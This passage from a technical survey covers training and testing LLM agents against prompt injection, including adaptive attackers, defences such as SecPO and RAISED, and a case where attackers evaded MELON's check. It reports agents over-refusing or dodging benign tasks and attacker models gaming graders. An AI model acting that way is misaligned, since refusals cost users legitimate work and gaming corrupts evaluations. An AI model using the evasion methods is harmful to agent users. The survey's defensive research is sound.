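Multiplying by success prevents the attacker from earning the reward with gibberish, which would also be hard to explain. Every 25 steps, the method rebuilds the dictionary from the old records and any new ones with an ES below 0.5, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward for one new trick or for returning to an old one. This matters because PIPETTE-Red trains against a frozen agent, the setting where Tava's attacker lost variety soonest.

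Suppose an attacker writes six injections for one task. Three succeed with a known strategy (ES = 1), one succeeds with a mostly new one (ES = 0.25), and two fail. Like CoDeL, PIPETTE-Red standardizes each reward separately. The weights here are 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. PIPETTE-Red also gives a small reward for correct formatting, which makes no difference if all six injections are well formed.

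| Injection | Advantage from success | Advantage from coverage | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, known strategy | +0.71 | −0.45 | +0.48 |
| Success, new strategy | +0.71 | +2.24 | +1.83 |
| Failure | −1.41 | −0.45 | −1.64 |

The new strategy is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as a known one, while a success with a known strategy is still rewarded more than a failure. If all six injections had succeeded, a success-only reward would have given no training signal, but the coverage term would still favor the new strategy.

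But a lone success with an ES below 1 would get the same +2.24 whether the ES was 0 or 0.75. A slight variation on a known trick can therefore earn as much as an entirely new one, and so can a familiar attack that the grader scores one point too low. An attacker might learn to exploit such errors, as RL-Hammer's attacker did with simpler measures.

The results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. PIPETTE-Red's dictionaries scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on the unseen ChatInject attacks, well above the other attackers' scores. The agents trained on its injections also had the lowest ASR in all four comparisons. The ASR result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the grader.

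The coverage reward may not fully explain PIPETTE-Red's results. PIPETTE-Red tried 12 task pairs per step, with six injections each, while the other two attackers tried four pairs per step, with 32 or 16 injections each. Over 250 steps, it attacked 3,000 randomly drawn pairs and the others attacked 1,000 each. Seeing each task more often could have produced more successes and more variety. A run with PIPETTE-Red's sampling but no coverage reward would separate the two effects.

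### The complete defence under attack

The full PIPETTE defence combines these injections with its own training method. The agent first learns to check each tool output for instructions and to check that every planned tool call serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making these checks and for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. A technique called self-distillation adds a training signal for individual tokens.

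The next table shows how the finished agents did against the two adaptive searches. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the model. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy. Utility includes episodes in which the agent was also hijacked.

| Agent | Added training | ASR, TAP | ASR, genetic search | Utility, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
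| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

PIPETTE's attack success rates range from 0% to 10%, even though the search could continue until an attack succeeded or it ran out of attempts. On GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search hijacked the original agent in 37 of the 40 cases and the trained agent in 4. Utility fell by 2.5 to 7.5 points under the genetic search, and by 10 points on Qwen3.6-27B under TAP.

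In the Llama results, PIPETTE-Red's more varied injections seem to account for more of the improvement than the new way of training on them. The highest ASR was 25% after ordinary reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's injections and 10% after the same training on PIPETTE-Red's. With the complete method, neither search exceeded 2.5%. The comparison is rough because these percentages represent only ten, four and one of the 40 cases.

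Static attacks rarely worked against the trained agents. He and colleagues ran five of them on 420 AgentDojo pairs each. The average ASR fell from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B, from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 17.7% to 0.5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 47.3% to 2.2% on GPT-OSS-20B. On Agent Security Bench, the trained agents had an ASR between 0.5% and 1.8%. Benign utility on AgentDojo stayed within about three points of the original on all four models and rose slightly on the two smaller ones. But static attacks barely distinguish between the defences. SecOPD also had an average ASR of 0.5% on AgentDojo's static attacks, yet the genetic search hijacked its agent six times as often as PIPETTE's.

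The adaptive results don't establish a worst case either. The model that wrote the injections had only four billion parameters, and an attacker with a stronger model or more attempts might do much better. Both searches also used their standard prompts, which gave no advice on defeating PIPETTE. The sample is small enough that even if no attack succeeds in 40 independent cases, the true success rate could be as high as 7%. However, the researchers chose the 40 pairs because static attacks had already hijacked an undefended agent on them, so these pairs are harder to defend than a random sample.

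PIPETTE also makes only one pass, collecting attacks on the original agent and then training the agent on them, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. Repeating the cycle is the natural next step, but He and colleagues expect that a new attacker might succeed too rarely against the trained agent to learn anything.

### When the worst attacks are all one kind

CVaR training concentrates on the tail, which may consist of a single family of attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose a list of 100 comments contains three families of attack. With α = 0.2, training uses the worst 20 comments. In the first round, all 20 are false corrections, and training cuts that family's success rate from 50% to 10% without affecting the other two.

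| Attack family | Comments | Success, round 1 | Weight in CVaR | Success, round 2 | Weight in CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False recipe corrections | 80 | 50% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| False service notices | 15 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 75% |
| Messages posing as the user | 5 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 25% |

With a fixed list of attacks, the concentration corrects itself, because the other families enter the tail in round 2 and the developer can see from the CVaR of 37.5% that the agent is still weak.

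Diversity can collapse when a trained attacker writes a new list for each round. During round 1, a success-only reward pushes it towards corrections, its most successful family, so its new list might contain 98 corrections and two notices. The tail then holds the two notices, which succeed 40% of the time, and 18 corrections, which succeed 10% of the time, so CVaR is 13%. The agent looks almost safe, although false notices work as often as before. The tail objective and the attacker's reward both favor whatever worked last, and together they can hide the agent's weakness to other families.

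A quota for each family prevents this. If the developer requires about a third of the new comments to come from each family, the worst 20 are all notices and CVaR returns to 40%. The quota has to apply when attacks are written, because reweighting can't restore a family that is no longer in the list. If the current attacker has stopped writing notices, the developer can get them from saved attackers or prompt a separate model to write them. The larger sample of notices also makes the estimate more reliable. With eight rollouts per notice, the standard error of the success rate is about 12 percentage points for two notices and 3 points for 33 equally strong ones.

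Worst-group weighting goes further by training only on the family with the highest average success rate, however few comments it has, until another family overtakes it. Suppose five comments out of 100 belong to a family that succeeds 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 10% of the time. CVaR at α = 0.2 is 22.5%, because the small family makes up only a quarter of the 20 comments that CVaR averages. The worst-group measure is 60%.

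Equal training weights for all three families would devote a third of training to corrections, which already fail 90% of the time. Worst-group weighting would give corrections no weight, so the agent may lose its resistance to them. A sensible compromise is to use the quota only when generating and testing attacks. In training, every family would get a minimum share, perhaps 10%, and the rest would go to the family the agent resists least.

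The developer also has to decide what the families are. A dictionary like PIPETTE's can suggest them, but it only describes strategies that attackers have already used. To estimate how the agent would handle an unknown family, the developer can leave one known family out of training and test the agent on it. If the agent resists false notices after training only on the other two families, it has probably learned something more general than a list of tricks. If it still obeys them 40% of the time, as it did before training, a new strategy may work just as well.

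## Updating the agent and keeping it useful

Once a developer has injections that work, training has to change the agent's weights so that those injections stop working. The developer can give the agent good answers to copy, give it pairs of good and bad answers, train it to behave as it would on the same page without the injection, or reward it for good episodes. Any of these methods can lower the attack success rate (ASR) but also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks, such as making shopping lists.

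In the formulas below, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is a context without an injection and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the same context with one. The original model is $\pi_0$ and the model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The response $y_w$ does the user's task, and $y_l$ follows the injection.

### Good answers and bad answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes a good answer more likely on a poisoned page by minimizing

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}}).$$

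StruQ, an early defence of this kind, puts untrusted text in its own message type and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instructions outside it. The method takes little compute and needs just one good answer per example. But the loss depends only on that answer, so it doesn't directly penalize the answer a hijacked model would give.

SecAlign added the bad answer. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, builds the pairs automatically from a general collection of instructions with accompanying texts, planting a second instruction at the start or end of each text. The good answer is what the original model writes for the clean example, and the bad answer is what it writes for the planted instruction alone. Let $m_\theta(x)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid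 x)}$ be the model's log-odds in favor of the good answer, and $m_0(x)$ the original model's. Training then minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_0(x_{\text{inj}})\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original.

Meta-SecAlign resists fixed attack templates well but is vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen and colleagues tested it on SEP, a benchmark of single-turn tasks with injections in the accompanying text. With Llama-3.1-8B, static attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, while a genetic search with 800 attempts succeeded 89.1% of the time. Chen also led the work on StruQ and both versions of SecAlign, so the group is reporting the failure of its own earlier defence. They attribute the failure to the weak attacks used in training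 and the reference model in the loss.

### A simulated oracle

Under certain assumptions, DPO is equivalent to maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})$, the original model's behavior on the poisoned page. This penalty, like the one in GRPO, helps preserve the original model's tendency to obey injections.

Chen and colleagues therefore ask what the ideal reference would be. Their imaginary "oracle" model responds to a poisoned page as if the injection were absent, and responds to a clean page exactly as the original model does. Together, these two requirements give

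$$\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Nobody has such a model, but the developer can still compute its output probabilities during training. The developer made each poisoned page by adding an injection to a clean one, so running the original model on the clean page is enough. The SecPO loss (for "secure preference optimization") therefore takes the original model's log-odds from the clean page:

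$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})-m_0(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big).$$

For any single pair, SecPO's gradient points in the same direction as DPO's but has a different size. Suppose the original model's log-odds for the good answer are −20 on the poisoned recipe page and +60 on the clean one. Suppose also that training has raised the new model's log-odds on the poisoned page to +20. With β = 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4 for DPO and 0.1 × (20 − 60) = −4 for SecPO. The gradient's weight is $\sigma$ of minus that number, which is 0.018 for DPO and 0.982 for SecPO. DPO has almost stopped training on this pair, while SecPO continues at nearly full strength until the log-odds approach the clean page's +60.

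If an injection barely changes the original model's preferences, the DPO and SecPO losses are nearly the same. SecPO therefore gives extra weight to the injections that affect the original model most. In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the hijacked responses to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

### Affordable adversarial training

To get stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues search for injections against the current checkpoint at every training step. In each round, a commercial language model proposes eight injections for each example, the checkpoint responds to all of them, and a judge model rates how fully each response follows the injection on a scale from 1 to 10. The next round starts from the best injection and the judge's feedback. After 30 rounds, they train on the best of the 240 injections for each example.

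This avoids training an attacker, which is the compute-intensive part of co-training. The searches for all the examples in a batch also run in parallel. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 19,157 examples took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, and using the commercial models added a further cost. The compute saving over gradient-based search is less clear, because Chen and colleagues put the fastest gradient attacks at about one GPU-minute per example, or roughly 320 GPU-hours for the whole set.

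A developer can also reuse injections to train another model. Chen and colleagues saved the injections found against Llama and trained Qwen3.6-27B on them in seven hours on eight GPUs, with no new search. They call this offline adversarial training, though the attacks are fixed and were optimized against a different model.

The table gives ASR on 1,024 SEP examples. The genetic search and the tree search TAP had up to 800 attempts per example. PISmith, an attacker trained separately against each model, had ten.

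| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with stronger attacks | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

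On Qwen, the maximum success rate over the three attacks fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. Both changes contributed, and the new loss helped most when the injections came from another model. Training used none of these attacks, but the tasks are all single-turn and involve no tools.

SecPO's resistance carried over to agents, which is surprising because its defensive training contained no tool calls. On 80 AgentDojo cases, a genetic search with 800 attempts hijacked the undefended Qwen model in 81.3%, the Meta-SecAlign version in 78.8% and the SecPO version in 8.8%, or seven cases. In these tests the software also repeated the user's request after each tool output, so the result isn't due to the weights alone. On DTaP-Bench, which has 1,838 cases with fixed attacks on realistic agent tasks, the ASR was 50.8% without a defence, 45.9% with Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO.

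The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, such as a turnip comment disguised as a correction to the recipe. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task.

The paper's statement that nobody in the literature had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection is too strong, because ARLAS had already made web agents more resistant in 2025 by training them against a learning attacker. Chen and colleagues mention ARLAS but dismiss it because it gained about one point on AgentDojo. CoER, which they call concurrent work, also lowered an adaptive attacker's ASR through co-training. They acknowledge that companies have proprietary methods; GPT-Red is one. The narrower claim that SecPO is the first published method to withstand hundreds of adaptive attempts is also open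 to dispute, since PIPETTE held a weaker genetic search to 5% ASR on the same Qwen model. SecPO contributes a loss function, a source of strong attacks that needs no attacker training, and a public set of those attacks.

### Reproducing the clean behavior

DPO rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of a good answer and a bad one. Dhouib and colleagues point out that the good answer can also become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls further. SecPO's gradient has the same direction as DPO's for each pair, so SecPO doesn't rule this out either.

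Their method, RAISED, makes the clean behavior itself the target. It aims for

$$B_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})\equiv B_0(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $B$ is the distribution over the rest of the episode. The equivalence means that the trained agent on the poisoned page should complete the user's task, and do what the attacker wants, exactly as often as the original agent would on the clean page. This is the same ideal as SecPO's oracle, but RAISED trains the agent to match it token by token:

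$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the clean history before token $i$, and $h_i'$ is either the same history or a version of it with injections. The method is called self-distillation because the teacher $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the student.

The loss keeps the agent close to its original behavior on clean histories. On poisoned histories, it trains the agent to ignore the injection while still using the rest of the page, because an agent that ignored the whole recipe could not predict that the next action should add lentils.

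Dhouib and colleagues compared three training objectives by training Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 episodes with each one, then measuring how far its predictions had moved on 500 ordinary questions. The KL divergence was 0.044 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.029 after DPO and 0.001 after self-distillation. They don't claim that this drift causes the loss of usefulness, but the results show how much defensive training can change a model's predictions on questions unrelated to attacks.

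They also describe seven tasks where some agents stopped at a step named in a tool output, as in the confirmation code example. The fine-tuned Gemma agent finished none of them, the agent trained with SecAlign++ (the recipe behind Meta-SecAlign) finished three, and the original and RAISED agents finished all seven. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't measure how common it is.

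RAISED deliberately trains on such steps. The frozen model writes small tool environments in which, for example, an error message gives the corrected name of a record or an apparently finished booking turns out to need confirmation. It then solves the task, and checks confirm that the solution works. The model writes the injections in a separate call, without seeing the user's request. Some of the legitimate guidance resembles an injection in style, so the agent can't simply learn to distrust commanding language. Dhouib and colleagues generated 10,000 episodes for each model and added injections to half of the training examples.

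| Model, benchmark and training | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo, original | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemma, AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn, original | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
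| Nemotron, AgentDojo, original | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo, RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% |

The biggest difference is on AgentDyn, where tool outputs often contain instructions that the agent should follow. With Gemma, SecAlign++ and RAISED both stopped nearly all attacks, but SecAlign++ lost 16 points of benign utility while RAISED lost less than two. The attacks are static, so the table is better evidence about utility than about robustness to worst-case attacks. RAISED also copies the original model's mistakes, because its training target is whatever that model would have done.

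SecOPD applies distillation to models that reason before they answer. It is "on-policy", which means that the student writes the response and the teacher supplies the target probabilities at every token of it. Applied to injections, the general form of such a loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})}\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}},y_{<t}),\ \pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}},y_{<t})\big),$$

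where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The student can learn to recover from its own false starts, which a fixed set of correct episodes doesn't contain. The price is that it has to generate new responses throughout training.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD twice, once on SecOPD's original data and once with their own stronger injections replacing the original ones. The stronger injections lowered the genetic search's ASR on SEP from 86.7% to 34.4% and the ASR on DTaP-Bench from 48.4% to 15.5%. Utility hardly changed. With the same stronger injections and the model's reasoning switched off, the genetic search's ASR was 60.9% after DPO and 13.3% after SecPO. But PISmith's ASR was lowest after SecOPD, at 0.4%, so neither SecPO nor SecOPD is best against every attack.

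### Matching activations

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes it expensive to train on every one. Activation consistency training avoids this by comparing the model's internal states just before it starts to write. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, minimize

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t]-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2,$$

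where $h[\ell,t]$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $T$ contains the tokens that both contexts have in common at the end. There are usually only about six of these, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The developer can compute the clean activations once and store them, and needs no target answers. To protect usefulness, the researchers add the same loss on ordinary prompts.

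They compared this with output consistency training, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to respond to a poisoned prompt as it originally responded to the clean one. They trained five reasoning models on about 500 injections and 500 ordinary prompts, then used GRPO to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models. Matching activations gave a lower attack success rate than output consistency training on four of the five models.

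The GPT-OSS-20B results are the clearest evidence against relying on static tests. On one static benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. But the trained attacker succeeded more often after output training (57.4%) than after activation training (37.0%). Neither method made Gemma-4-E4B robust. Output training made Phi-4-reasoning more resistant than activation training did, but also worse at its ordinary tasks.

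All of these tests were single-turn. An agent reads something new before every action, so the developer would need a clean and a poisoned version of the context at each step. Fixing the activations at six tokens also leaves the injection in the context, where the model can still attend to it later in its response. The method is attractive for long reasoning traces, but it needs testing on agents.

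### Rewards and the channel of the attack

Reinforcement learning scores what the agent does instead of prescribing it, so it can teach an agent to complete tasks that the original model failed and penalize a harmful action that occurs several steps after the injection. But it needs many rollouts, and each must be judged reliably. It also doesn't necessarily give the lowest ASR. In He and colleagues' comparison of three attackers, fine-tuning on the collected injections gave a lower ASR than reinforcement learning in all six cases.

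The two approaches can be combined, as in PIPETTE's distillation stage. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, combine GRPO with a penalty for departing from the model's own clean reasoning:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda_{\text{KL}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)-\lambda_{\text{trace}}L_{\text{trace}}.$$

The trace loss covers selected tokens of the reasoning that the model wrote before the attack. At each one it is

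$$\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{0}\,\|\,p^{c})-(1-\alpha)\log p^{c}(z),$$

where $p^0$ and $p^c$ are the model's predictions before and after the attack, $z$ is the original token, and $\alpha$ here balances the two terms. The loss applies only if the first answer was correct and the injected information is false, so the model doesn't learn to defend a wrong answer or to reject valid evidence. About 15% of the training examples are benign, for the same reason.

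TRACER is mainly about the channel that carries the injection. Mishra and colleagues tested six checkpoints that they had trained against hostile follow-up messages. Attacks sent as follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time, but the same text succeeded 53% of the time when presented as a retrieved document. The resistance that the checkpoints had learned depended more on the channel than on the content of the attack.

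Training Qwen2.5-3B on retrieved documents cut the attack success rate in that channel from 65.5% to 6.1%. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave an average of 13.9% across all four channels tested, and a seven-billion-parameter model reached 9.4%. But the tasks were school mathematics problems, and the channels were text formatted to look like documents or tool outputs. An attack counted as successful if the model had solved the problem before the injection and got it wrong afterwards. Developers should still put each kind of injection into web pages, emails and files, because resistance in one may not extend to the others.

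### Safety by doing less

An agent can lower its ASR by refusing tasks, stopping early or ignoring what its tools return. Suppose an agent has an ASR of 40% and completes 80% of clean tasks. If it refuses nine tasks in ten at random, its ASR falls to 4% and its completion rate on clean tasks falls to 8%, though its judgement has not improved.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that defensive training often works in a similar way. They ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with a limit of ten steps and inserted harmless phrases that resemble attacks into about 30% of the tool outputs. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 or 2024. In the table, a valid first action is a well-formed tool call made before the agent had read any tool output.

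| Model and training | Valid first action | Tasks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 96.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 97.9% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 99.0% |

The paper's abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for undefended models, but the 99% comes from Mistral and the 13% from Llama. Mistral timed out on half its tasks without a defence, so SecAlign doubled its rate, and it nearly tripled Llama's. Those are still severe losses, and the failures on the first action can't be a response to suspicious text, because the agent had not seen any yet.

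The cause may lie in the training data. In the example Li and Zhao give from their version of SecAlign, the preferred answer refuses to follow the file's instructions and says they look adversarial. Meta-SecAlign, whose preferred answer simply does the user's task, added only one point to the timeout rate. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against teaching an agent to refuse, but much weaker evidence against preference optimization in general.

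Their other test used 1,000 prompts, all adversarial according to the abstract but half benign according to the appendix. The researchers selected 350 difficult ones. Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks in this subset before training, 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. However, they had picked 160 of the 289 attacks because the original model refused them and a defended one complied, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. Many of the attacks were also harmful requests from a user, which these defences don't address. The false alarms are more relevant to agents. The model trained with StruQ refused 70.5% of harmless technical texts containing words such as "override" or "ignore".

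Much of this criticism doesn't apply to later methods. On the same 97 AgentDojo tasks, SecPO's Qwen model completed 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for the original, and RAISED lost one point on Gemma. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, SecPO's model and the original both completed 71.7%. The newer models are also larger and more capable, so some of the improvement may not come from the training method. SecAlign++ still has the problem on AgentDyn when used with Gemma. Chen and colleagues also report that Opus 5.0, a frontier model from Anthropic, completed only 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals were a large part of the reason.

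### Two checkpoints with the same ASR

A developer needs to measure more than ASR to catch this kind of damage during training. The invented figures below show how the shopping agent performs before training and at two checkpoints, each time on 200 clean and 200 attacked tasks. The agent is also tested on a further set of clean tasks in which a necessary step appears only in a tool output, as when a recipe continues on a second page.

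| | Original | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Benign utility | 80% | 79% | 62% |
| Utility under attack | 50% | 76% | 58% |
| Tasks with a step named in a tool output | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| Attacked tasks in which the agent opens the poisoned page | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The checkpoints are equally good if judged by ASR alone. Step 800 also has higher utility under attack than the original, because the original lost so many tasks to hijacks. But its benign utility has dropped, largely because the agent has started to ignore instructions that it needs, as the fourth row shows.

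The last row shows that step 800 is also less secure than its ASR suggests. Both checkpoints were hijacked eight times. At step 400 the agent opened the poisoned page in all 200 attacked tasks, so 4% of the injections it read succeeded. At step 800 it opened the page only 140 times, so 5.7% succeeded. The longer training made the agent avoid pages but did not make it any better at resisting the injections it read.

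Both the training batches and the tests should include clean tasks, some of which should require the agent to act on a tool's instructions. Otherwise, the agent can lower its loss by distrusting everything it reads. Recording whether the agent's first action on a clean task is a valid tool call can reveal the failures that Li and Zhao found, and it takes only one model call per task.

When choosing between checkpoints, the developer should compare ASRs only where utility is similar. Tetteh and Fleming do this for simulated robots, because a robot can avoid hazards by no longer doing its job. They call the approach "held return". When they tightened the safety constraints in several ways on one navigation task, the return collapsed towards zero, yet the safety cost of the worst 10% of episodes was still more than five times the budget. On two walking and running tasks, several methods met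 the budget with the return intact. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail risk is controllable when the policy already produces plenty of safe and successful episodes. The equivalent for an agent is the share of attacked tasks that it finishes without being hijacked. If that share is close to zero, a heavier penalty for hijacks will probably produce refusals, and the developer should first train the agent to do its tasks.

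The developer can decide before training that benign utility may fall by at most three points, discard every checkpoint that loses more, and choose the one with the lowest worst-case ASR from the rest. This rule would exclude step 800. Enforcing it requires more tasks than most benchmarks contain. At a utility of 80%, the standard error is about four points on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and five on AgentDyn's 60, so when the measured loss is one point, the real loss could be several. Running the original model and the checkpoint several times on the same tasks makes the difference between them easier to measure, but testing whether it holds beyond the benchmark requires new tasks.

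## Testing the trained agent against adaptive attackers

A trained agent can resist every injection its developer has tried and still be easy to hijack with a new one. To check for this, the developer has to stop changing the agent and then attack it. The test attacker should differ from the one used in training, know how the defence works, revise its injections based on how the agent responds, and have a stated budget. Before late 2025, few published defences had been tested against such an attacker.

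### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. They achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the twelve, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after each tool output. Four add a separate detector that looks for injections or jailbreaks. Two rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The remaining three (StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers) train the model itself. Circuit Breakers and one of the prompt defences address jailbreaks, and the rest address prompt injection.

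For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from methods that used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human contestants. For reinforcement learning, they gave the attacking model the part of the paper that explains the defence, then trained it with GRPO. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising injections using the agent's responses and a critic model's scores, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

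The table shows the search's results on 80 AgentDojo cases. PIGuard is one of the detectors. The median covers only cases where the search succeeded.

| Agent | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries to first success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B trained with Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
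| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 53.6% |

Meta-SecAlign's training cut the static ASR to a seventh of its original value, but its main effect against the search was to raise the median number of queries from 14 to 37. Nasr and colleagues attribute such failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. They point out that this approach had already failed for image classifiers, which gained real robustness only from training on attacks optimized against the current model, and only to the kinds of attack used in training.

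The 90% figure doesn't apply to every agent. GPT-5 Mini resisted a quarter of the cases without any defence and about half with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too, but didn't test this.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON, one of the defences with a secret check, runs the agent a second time with a dummy request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The attacker's search hijacked Llama-3.3-70B in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know this. With full knowledge of MELON, the attacker wrote injections that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

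More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each submission, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants because it sets their combined results against a single search run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

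Only 0.4% of submissions succeeded in the challenge that combined MELON with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so averaging over attempts would hide the contestants' success.

Among later trained defences, SecPO has faced the most similar test. A search made 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases and succeeded in 8.8% of them. PIPETTE faced about 250 attempts on each of 40 cases. In both studies, the researchers who built the defence also ran the attacks, using automated attackers. CoER's main adaptive attacker came from its own training run, and the results for RAISED and ToolHazard-Align come from fixed attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every injection from a human contest, but the contestants had written those injections for older models. None of these tests was as demanding as a contest against the finished agent.

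### From the cheapest test to the most expensive

The developer should start with a static suite because it takes little compute and can quickly rule out a bad checkpoint. The same run should include clean tasks to measure benign utility. A high ASR means that the agent needs more training, but a low ASR is only weak evidence of robustness, as GPT-5 Mini's 0% and 75% show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them.

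The test should next include attack families that the developer kept out of training. If the shopping agent was trained only on false recipe corrections, these might be false notices from the list service. The test should also vary where the injection appears. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested agents in more than 50 simulated environments modeled on services such as Gmail and PayPal. Injections in tools and in skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, worked more often than injections in ordinary content. An agent trained only on poisoned web pages could therefore fail when the injection is in a tool's description.

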